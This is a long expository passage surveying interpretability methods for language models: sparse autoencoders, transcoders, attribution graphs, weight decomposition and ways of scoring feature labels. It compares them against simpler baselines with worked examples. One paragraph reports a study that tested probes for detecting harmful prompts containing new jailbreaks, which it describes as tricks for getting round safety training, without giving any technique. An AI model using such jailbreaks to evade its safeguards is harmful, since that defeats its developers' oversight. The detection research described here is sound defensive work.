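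The entries of f are better candidates for names than the original neurons for two reasons. First, f does not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, because rotating the layer's axes would rotate the rows and columns of the SAE in the same way and leave f unchanged. Second, each entry is active on only a few tokens, so a person or a language model can collect the passages containing them and look for what they have in common. (A later section covers how to score the resulting label.) However, training rewards short descriptions of the activations, with no reference to concepts. The hope is that the shortest descriptions use the same building blocks as the network.

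### From a one-layer model to Claude

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used an SAE on a one-layer transformer and found features including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. One feature was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

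The original penalty makes active features too weak. For a feature with a true strength of 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 if λ is 0.2. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed this by using one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to set its strength. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries for each token. BatchTopK keeps an average of k entries per token across a batch, so a complicated token can have more features than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

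Some entries never become active. Barez and colleagues write that these dead features can make up 10 to 50 per cent of the total in a poorly tuned SAE.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computed them. A transcoder imitates a computation instead. It reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

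output ≈ W_out × ReLU(W_in × input + b_in) + b_out

A transcoder uses the same formula as a simple MLP layer, but it has many more hidden units and is trained so that nearly all of them are zero for any given token.

With transcoders in several layers, a researcher can calculate how much one feature contributes to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature in an early layer has an activation of 2, and that the direction it writes has a dot product of 0.4 with the direction a later "Texas" feature reads. The Dallas feature then directly adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the Texas feature's input. An attribution graph shows the features active for one prompt, with an arrow for each such contribution.

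Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made graphs like this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. For each prompt, they fixed the attention patterns at the values the real model computed and added what the transcoders failed to reproduce as separate error nodes. The contributions to each feature then add up exactly, and a program can delete the unimportant ones.

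When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". The researchers checked this by replacing the activations of the Texas features with those of California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence because they made the change in the real model, whereas the graph describes a copy with transcoders in it.

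The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from those successes. Even a successful graph does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

### What the rebuilt activations leave out

To measure how much the rebuilding error matters, researchers replace x by x̂ inside the language model and see how its predictions change. The usual score is

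loss recovered = (L with the layer at zero − L with x̂) / (L with the layer at zero − L intact)

where L is the average loss. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of about 0.94 to 0.98. These sound nearly perfect, but setting a layer to zero can ruin a model, which makes the scale generous. If the intact loss is 3 and the loss with the layer at zero is 10, a score of 0.97 means a loss of 3.21. The model then gives the right token, on a typical occasion, only 81 per cent of its former probability.

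In 2024, OpenAI found that passing GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features reduced the model's performance to roughly that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

Allowing more features to be active reduces the error but makes the description longer. The SAEs with scores of 0.94 to 0.98 had about 1,100 to 2,000 active features at a time. Nobody could read through that many for every token, even if each had a correct name.

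Researchers can experiment on single features without introducing the SAE's reconstruction error. To change a feature from f to f′, they add only W_d(f′ − f) to the original activations. The part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place, though it remains unexplained.

### Splitting and absorption

The designer chooses how many features an SAE has, and this choice changes which concepts the features represent, so an SAE can't be used to determine how many concepts a network has. In Templeton's smallest SAE, which had one million features, one feature represented San Francisco. With 4 million features there were two for the city, and with 34 million there were eleven. This feature splitting can be useful, as when a feature for "bank" divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but Barez and colleagues note that it can also produce features that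 merely detect one word.

Absorption is more troublesome for anyone who relies on the features' names. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" by (0, 1). The network's activations for "short" are (1, 1), because it has both properties, and those for other words starting with S are (1, 0). An SAE with one feature for each property would represent "short" with two feature activations of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If its second feature instead pointed along (0.71, 0.71), a single activation of 1.41 would reconstruct "short" exactly, and the penalty would be only 1.41λ.

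An encoder can easily do this by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for the first feature and ReLU(1.41x₂) for the second. The first feature is then active on every word beginning with S except "short". Both versions reconstruct all the activations perfectly, but training leads to the one in which the first feature misses "short". Someone who looked up the texts that activate this feature would see only words beginning with S and would have no reason to suspect that one was missing.

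David Chanin and colleagues named this phenomenon and found cases of it in real language models. One can detect it by training an ordinary classifier for the same property and looking for tokens where the classifier responds strongly but the feature does not activate. More training doesn't necessarily help. In one set of results in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a standard absorption score rose from 0.11 with the least data to 0.34 with the most, while the loss recovered stayed close to 0.97.

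### Different seeds and random parts

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can find different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, using different random seeds, and only about 30 per cent of the features matched. Barez and colleagues say that frequent, clear features tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot.

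This is the problem of identifiability again, because when there are more directions than dimensions, the same activations can have several short descriptions. In the triangle, the first two features' directions add up to (0.5, 0.87). An SAE that learned this sum as a separate feature could describe the pair with one active entry instead of two, and the activations would not show which description the network uses.

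Features can be checked directly only in artificial data, where the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations by combining about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, all four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

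When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, and BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. TopK's success seems to depend on knowing how many features to keep. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 128 artificial features in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent when it kept 50 entries instead of 20. For a real language model, nobody knows the right number. Real features are also unlikely to be arranged at random, so these percentages may not apply to real models, but they show that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

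Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They compared normal SAEs with partly random versions. In one, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting positions. In another, the encoder's weights were fixed, and in a third, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
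| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of the written labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version's directions are only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting position, but since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can still have a learned part up to 0.6 times its length. Learned directions may therefore still be useful despite the results in the table, but a label score of 0.90 is poor evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features, since restricted versions score almost as high.

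In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE, by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several settings these SAEs scored about as well overall as SAEs for trained models. This is probably because even an untrained transformer gives each token its own starting vector, so an SAE can find a direction for the word "bank". The label "bank" would be correct, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned.

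### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAE features are the concepts that a network uses, they should help with practical tasks, such as training a probe to detect some property of a text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried this with harmful requests. The researchers expected a probe that used a few SAE features to pick up fewer accidental patterns than one that used all the raw activations, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar prompts. They tested this on prompts containing new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) reports that ordinary probes handled these prompts almost perfectly and that the SAE probes did worse. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

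Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test with 113 yes-or-no datasets, on subjects from grammar to the sports that athletes play. For each dataset, they selected the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They also applied five standard methods to the raw activations of the same model, Gemma-2-9B. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the five methods improved results when they chose the best method for each dataset without seeing the test data.

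With plenty of data, a practitioner who could also use sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes would choose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and his average result would be slightly worse than without them. SAE probes also did not help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Compared directly with ordinary logistic regression, they did no better when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

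An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of baseline might explain it. Their SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2 per cent of datasets when they used only the last token. The share rose to 19.6 per cent when the probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline also used the whole text. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had found a strong baseline.

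A feature's label can be too broad. One feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it was never active on the French phrase. A better label would have been "the English words 'living room'".

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both concept detection and steering (changing activations to make a model write about a chosen concept). They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for two Gemma models. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including difficult cases in which a related word had another meaning. For steering, another language model rated each answer on its use of the concept, fluency and relevance, with a combined score from 0 to 2.

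| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

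The first method takes the average activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It needs only 144 example texts for each concept and beats the SAE on both tasks.

Much of the poor detection seems to come from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the example texts to find the best feature for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAE often had a suitable feature, but under a different label. However, counting words did almost as well, which suggests that detecting these concepts was fairly easy. Choosing a better detector did not improve steering.

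Steering towards a language gave a similar result in a 2026 benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss. A direction calculated from the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.5, and one calculated from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

### Better labels and other uses

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, responded to *AxBench* by replacing the feature labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions with subjects such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured how much of each post it was active on and found the tag that best matched this activity. After removing rare tags and features with little influence on the output, they kept the 50 best matches in each forum. Steering with these features scored close to *AxBench*'s published result for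 LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still did worse than asking the model to mention the subject.

This shows that some SAE features control what their labels describe, and the result hardly changed when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the check on influence. But it concerns the best-matching features for popular subjects, so we can infer little from it about a typical feature. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than it had in *AxBench*, probably because "baseball" is an easier instruction than many of the old labels. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form of damage to the model and recommend it for research more than for products.

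Newer kinds of SAE have not clearly solved these problems. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement in probing that was not statistically significant. Matryoshka SAEs train small sets of features inside larger ones, so general features must work without the specific ones. This should discourage absorption, but in the artificial test of Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs recovered no more of the rare-feature data than most other designs.

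Another approach changes the language model so that its activations fit the SAE. Barez and colleagues describe 2026 work that fine-tunes the two together and keeps the SAE's directions close to perpendicular, so that each set of activations has only one description. This removes the ambiguity, but the explanation applies to the altered model, not the original.

The better defence of SAEs is that people have been using them to detect known concepts, when they may be more useful for discovering new ones. All the methods that beat them in *AxBench* need someone to name the concept first, whereas an SAE produces a list of features without that. Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples of such discoveries. One involved a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, where one of the best features for telling them apart responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full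 stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style.

The other example was a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical text but often didn't match the dataset's labels, and many of the mismatched sentences were in fact ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and judged a quarter of the labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe.

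Even here the SAE's advantage was modest, because the researchers could also find the full stops and the mislabelled sentences by looking at where an ordinary probe responded most strongly. The SAE is more convenient, because its features and their labels already exist, and it can separate patterns that one probe would mix together. To show that this matters, someone would have to use an SAE to find an unsuspected fault in a model and compare the effort with that of a team without one. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and attribute many of the disagreements about SAEs to differences in tasks and baselines.

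### How much of a model the features account for

The fully trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in one layer's activations, but even a small part of the variance can strongly affect the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues used a stricter test. They replaced all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same, which it did about half the time.

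All these figures include every feature, whether or not anyone has named it correctly. One feature in the probing study identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its published label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The wrong label makes no difference to how well the feature helps rebuild the activations. To find the share of a model's behaviour that correctly named features account for, researchers would have to test every label, set the features whose labels fail to their average values, and measure the loss. The result could be no more reliable than the label tests, which have to be automated when there are millions of features.

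## Splitting trained weights into components

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders do not show which of a network's own weights produce a feature such as "Texas", or which ones use it later. Parameter decomposition works on the weights directly, rewriting each trained weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices in the hope that each does one job that people can name.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all the attention and MLP weights of a small language model in this way. The team, led by researchers at the company Goodfire, calls its method adversarial parameter decomposition.

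### One matrix, two jobs

Each matrix in the sum has rank one, meaning it is the product uvᵀ of two vectors. It takes the dot product of the input with v, which gives a single number, and outputs u multiplied by that number. The matrix therefore responds only to the part of the input that lies along v, and its output always lies along u.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, and its two outputs are 3x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. Its four weights are 3, −1, 1 and 3. We can write the outputs as the sum of two pieces:

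(3x₁ − x₂, x₁ + 3x₂) = (x₁ + x₂) × (1, 2) + (x₁ − x₂) × (2, −1)

Piece A reads x₁ + x₂ and writes along (1, 2), while piece B reads x₁ − x₂ and writes along (2, −1).

| Input | Piece A | Piece B | Whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (0, 0) | (2, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (4, −2) | (4, −2) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 4) | (4, −2) | (6, 2) |

All four weights affect the output for (1, 1), but A is the only piece that does. If most inputs resemble those in the first two rows, each piece has its own function, and someone could name it by looking at the inputs where it affects the output.

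The weights alone do not determine this split. The outputs also equal x₁ × (3, 1) + x₂ × (−1, 3), which is equally correct but needs both pieces for each of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). Whether A and B are the better split depends on which inputs occur.

A matrix can also be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns. Bushnaq and colleagues allow this because a network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, and each feature may need its own piece.

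### What the pieces have to satisfy

The pieces must add up to the original weights. Training makes the difference between their sum and the original weights small, and the program keeps the remainder as an extra piece so that the total is exact.

A second network reads the language model's activations and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. Training penalises high values of g so that as few pieces as possible matter for each input.

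The important pieces should also be sufficient whatever happens to the others. To check this, the program multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, and a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. The leftover piece always counts as unimportant. The model built from these pieces should give nearly the same probabilities for the next token as the original model.

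Useless decompositions could pass a test that only removes all the unimportant pieces together. In the small example, we could add a piece C, which reads x₁ and writes along (3, 1), and a piece D, which is its exact negative. The four pieces still add up to the original weights. For the input (2, 0), C alone gives the correct output of (6, 2), so the program could count one important piece instead of two, A and B. But if only D is removed, the output is (12, 4). Without the requirement that the output also stay correct when only some of the unimportant pieces are removed, a decomposition could contain a made-up piece for every training text, and it would reveal nothing about how the network works.

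Finally, each piece should be simple. Restricting each piece to rank one helps, but a single rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. The penalty on importance doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for one piece that matters on 500 of 1,000 tokens as for two pieces that matter on 250 each. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece matters. This penalty is 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,480, for the single piece and 2 × 250 × log₂(251), or about 3,990, for the two pieces together, so splitting lowers the total.

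### From attributions to an adversary

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe its faults in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Every component took up as much memory as the whole network. Users had to decide beforehand how many components each input could use, and the method found the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a narrow range of settings. It also estimated importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

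The stochastic version of the method, from June 2025, replaced the full-sized components with rank-one pieces and the gradients with trained estimates of importance. It tested those estimates by choosing r at random. It recovered the mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where the first method had failed.

But random choices can miss serious faults. Suppose 200 pieces judged unimportant affect a token's score, half of them adding 0.1 at full strength and half subtracting 0.1. With random strengths, these effects nearly cancel, and the total usually stays within about 0.8 of zero. Keeping only the positive ones at full strength raises the score by 10. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random choices alone, they could find values of r that made the model's predictions worse than random.

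Their adversarial version therefore also searches for the most harmful values of r. An optimisation program, the adversary, repeatedly adjusts r to increase the error, while training changes the pieces and their importances to reduce it. But an adversary can be too strict. If the 200 small effects are just interference from features in superposition, a good description of the model should be able to leave them out. So in the main test, the adversary must use the same r for a given piece across a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit accidents in a single text.

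### How well the pieces rebuild the model

The language model in the 2026 study has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table of token vectors. The researchers allowed 38,912 pieces for its 24 matrices. Training used only about 10,000 of them, and an average of 205 had some importance at each token.

| Version of the model | Loss | Point in the original's training with the same loss |
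|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength, no leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The components add up to almost the same model, but using only the roughly 205 that count as important at each token makes it much worse. The loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12 per cent of its training.

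The gap is bigger when an adversary chooses r. After it had searched for harmful values for 20 steps, the divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83, where 0 means exact agreement. After 320 steps it was 40. Even a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8. So removing certain combinations of "unimportant" pieces ruins the model, although finding those combinations takes a long search.

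Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the pieces with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, the pieces raised the loss less than the transcoders did. This comparison favoured the pieces because they were trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output. When both methods were trained for the same goals, the pieces were no longer clearly better overall, but they still did better when the test differed from the training goal.

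To test whether the pieces had recognisable functions, the researchers showed a language model several passages in which a piece was important and one in which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The pieces did about as well as standard transcoders, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. That cutoff seems reasonable, since leaving out the weaker importances raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

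Because of feature splitting, the number of features in a transcoder or sparse autoencoder depends on how many the designer allows. The transcoders used nearly all the features they were allowed. By contrast, when the researchers raised the number of pieces allowed from half to four times the original number, the count in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly stricter definition of use. This steady count is encouraging, but it doesn't show that every run finds the same pieces. Testing that requires comparing runs with different random seeds piece by piece.

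### Attention across several heads

Parameter decomposition can also help explain attention patterns, which Anthropic's attribution graphs held fixed. A rank-one piece of a query or key matrix can cover every head in its layer. In the model's second layer, which Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, each of these pieces spanned more than one head.

One query piece and one key piece in this layer matter at nearly every token. Together they make each token attend to the ones just before it. They interact strongly at short distances in several heads, although researchers usually credit such behaviour to a "previous token head". One head in the layer does fit that description, putting about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

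Another query piece is hard to name. It responds strongly to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before them, because a query has an effect only if it matches a key, and those words supply the matching keys. "Linking verbs" is therefore too broad a label, but "the phrase 'it is'" would be too narrow, because the piece can also connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

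### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and estimated new importances for this prediction alone, first without an adversary. Six pieces were enough, and on their own they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the complete model did. Four of them seemed to carry information about being female from "princess" to "lost", while the other two seemed to respond to the verb and make a pronoun like "her" more likely.

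When an adversary could switch other pieces on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A second search trained against the adversary and kept 150 pieces, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. Drori's pruned circuits had the same weakness.

The six pieces do reflect something in the complete model, though. They match the strongest paths among the 150, and removing one of the four from the complete model changed its top prediction to "his". Their names are less certain, because one of the four is active on female names and in passages about women but also in other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

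### Changing one job by hand

Splitting weights into components with separate jobs should make it possible to edit one behaviour without disturbing others. In the small example, changing the direction that A writes from (1, 2) to (5, 0) gives outputs of 7x₁ + 3x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. All four weights change, but the output for (1, −1) is still (4, −2). Someone studying the weights one at a time would be unlikely to find this edit.

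Bushnaq and colleagues tried the same thing with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". In the third layer they found six pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the direction that one of these pieces writes with a direction that makes the letter "o" more likely, aiming to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". Raising the score for "o" after every colon would also have changed the predictions after colons that aren't part of emoticons, which most aren't.

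The edit produced the intended change, with some side effects. The researchers also trained a LoRA adapter to make the same change. With 10 example passages, the adapter disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. Editing by hand may therefore be useful where examples are scarce, but it is not yet more precise. The researchers chose this task because the model happened to have a few pieces devoted to it, so most other edits would probably be harder.

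### Using activations as a guide

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) proposed activation-supported decomposition, a method they could apply to larger models. The weights can be split in many ways, so the method uses the model's activations to help choose a split. It trains a sparse encoder much like that of a sparse autoencoder. Each entry of the encoder represents a feature and switches one rank-one piece of the weights on or off, so the feature indicates when that piece is in use.

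The method judges the pieces by how well the active ones reproduce the output of their own matrix:

Wx ≈ sum over active pieces of u × (vᵀx)

Adversarial decomposition evaluates the components using the model's final predictions, which may be many layers away from the matrix being split. Cao and colleagues argue that a target close to the matrix makes training easier in deep models.

The tests covered one matrix in each of three models. In Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, an attention output matrix was split into 36,864 pieces, of which an average of 32 were active at each token. The table shows how often a language model found the odd one out among five passages. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

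| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported decomposition | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder treated as a decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Adversarial decomposition | 37% | 20% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues also used a separate sparse autoencoder to select features at the matrix's output, then removed from the weights the pieces most closely linked to each feature. On Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen feature as when they removed random pieces. For adversarial decomposition, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

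These are poor results for adversarial decomposition, but they come from the developers of a competing method. Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for adversarial decomposition on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues list that penalty among the settings that most need tuning. Cao and colleagues report that adjusting the penalty automatically did not change their conclusions. Poor tuning may still explain some of the gap, but anyone who wants to use adversarial decomposition on a large model now has to show that it works there.

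Activation-supported decomposition drops two of the original requirements. Its pieces don't have to add up to the weights, and nothing tests whether the active pieces remain sufficient when others are switched on. Cao and colleagues removed these requirements because including them had mixed or harmful effects on the scores. Without them, piece C would be acceptable, since it gives the right output for (2, 0). But subtracting C from the weights changes the output for (1, 1) from (2, 4) to (−1, 3), even if the encoder never switches C on for that input. The editing results suggest that such damage is limited, but they cover only features at the matrix's own output, not the model's predictions.

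A local target can also favour the wrong part of a matrix's output. Later layers may ignore a large part of that output and depend heavily on a small part, but a method that minimises the squared error at the matrix will use its components to reproduce the large part.

Cao and colleagues decomposed a complete model, GPT-2 small, into 442,368 pieces across its 72 matrices. They used the decomposition to study how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where it has to choose "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads do this. The decomposition found pieces within those heads that respond to repeated names, and removing one query piece and one key piece largely suppressed a head's known attention pattern. However, some pieces were too general. One responded to any token that follows a name, while the known mechanism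 has to pick out the token that follows "John".

### How much depends on the method

Nobody knows the true pieces of a real language model, so the best evidence that decomposition finds parts that exist comes from toy networks with known mechanisms. In a real model, the pieces found partly reflect what the decomposition's training rewards. Bushnaq and colleagues describe rank one and the frequency penalty as stand-ins for simplicity, which they have no general way to measure. If a mechanism needs a matrix of rank two, the method has to split it and rely on a later clustering step to rejoin the pieces. Their clustering only joins pieces that matter at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose query is at one token and whose key is at another.

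The number of pieces found behind a single prediction also depends on the settings. The researchers used an importance penalty of 0.09 for the sentence about the princess, which gave 150 pieces, and 0.05 for a similar sentence about a prince, which gave 160. Different penalties would give different counts, so these figures reflect the choice of penalty as well as the model. The researchers are also unsure how strong an adversary a decomposition should withstand. They suggest that it needs to survive the ablations somebody would realistically make, which is sensible for editing but gives no fixed standard for calling a piece real.

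The amount of computation required may be the most immediate obstacle. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the language model. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, training this network took about twice as much as training the language model, not counting the adversary's work. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for a narrow set of texts, which might take much less computation but would miss any pieces the model doesn't use on those texts.

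## Testing whether a name fits

If a language model can pick the odd one out among several passages, as in the tests of weight components, the other passages must have something in common. But this test doesn't use the component's name, and a component with one clear meaning can still have the wrong name. Researchers test a name by using it to predict what the component will do on text that wasn't used to choose the name.

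### Scoring a written label

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in 2023 for the 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 passages in which a neuron was active, and it generated a short label. They then gave it only the label and some other text, and it predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored 0.8 or more.

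Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, also describes two simpler tests. In detection, a language model reads the label and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether those tokens fit the label. The score for either test is

balanced accuracy = (share of active passages judged correctly + share of inactive passages judged correctly) / 2

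The score depends heavily on which inactive passages are chosen. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "Friday", and its label is "days of the week". A judge who sees 50 passages containing "Friday" will say yes to all 50. If one of 50 random inactive passages mentions Tuesday, the judge gets only that one wrong, and the score is (1 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99. If all 50 inactive passages mention other days, the judge gets every one wrong, and the score is 0.5, no better than guessing.

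A label can also be too narrow. If its writer saw only the feature's ten strongest activations, all on "Friday", the label may leave out "weekend" and "payday", which activate the feature more weakly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that can catch both mistakes. Labels are written from one set of articles and tested on another, and the test includes both strong and weak activations. It also includes passages where the feature is inactive, and in the harder ones a feature with a similar direction is active. Each of two language models writes labels and tests the other's.

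*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes another approach, in which a model writes new passages from the label to check whether they activate the feature. Most passages written from the label "days of the week" would not activate the "Friday" feature.

Chen found that a high score may have little to do with the label. He examined 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their labels. The passages with an active feature were 17 tokens long and nearly always had the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the label scored 0.838.

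The website had not kept the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks in the inactive passages were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. There was also little sign that the language models had used this shortcut. The finding therefore doesn't show that the labels are wrong, but a score should be compared with what a judge could achieve without the label. Chen made such a comparison on ordinary passages cut at random points. One scorer's guesses had a correlation of 0.331 with the activations of 49 features when it had the right labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among the features. The labels clearly carried information, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variance.

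Even a label that predicts activations perfectly may not describe what the component does to the output. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts that fitted its label, and whether changing its activation affected the model's use of the concept. Even the labels with the highest scores had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on the model's use of the concept. These results are for neurons, which are often polysemantic. Some sparse autoencoder features do control what their labels describe, as the steering experiments showed.

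*From Input to Output* (2026) proposes separate labels for the text that activates a feature and for the tokens that become more likely when someone strengthens the feature. For example, a feature that is active on "import" might raise the probability of "numpy", a widely used Python library, so either label alone would be accurate but incomplete.

### Describing activations in sentences

Some methods from 2026 describe all of a layer's activations at one token instead of naming features one by one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a few lines of English in place of the list of features. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives the activations as if they were the vector for a word and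 writes four or five short descriptions. A second copy, the reconstructor, estimates the activations from these descriptions alone.

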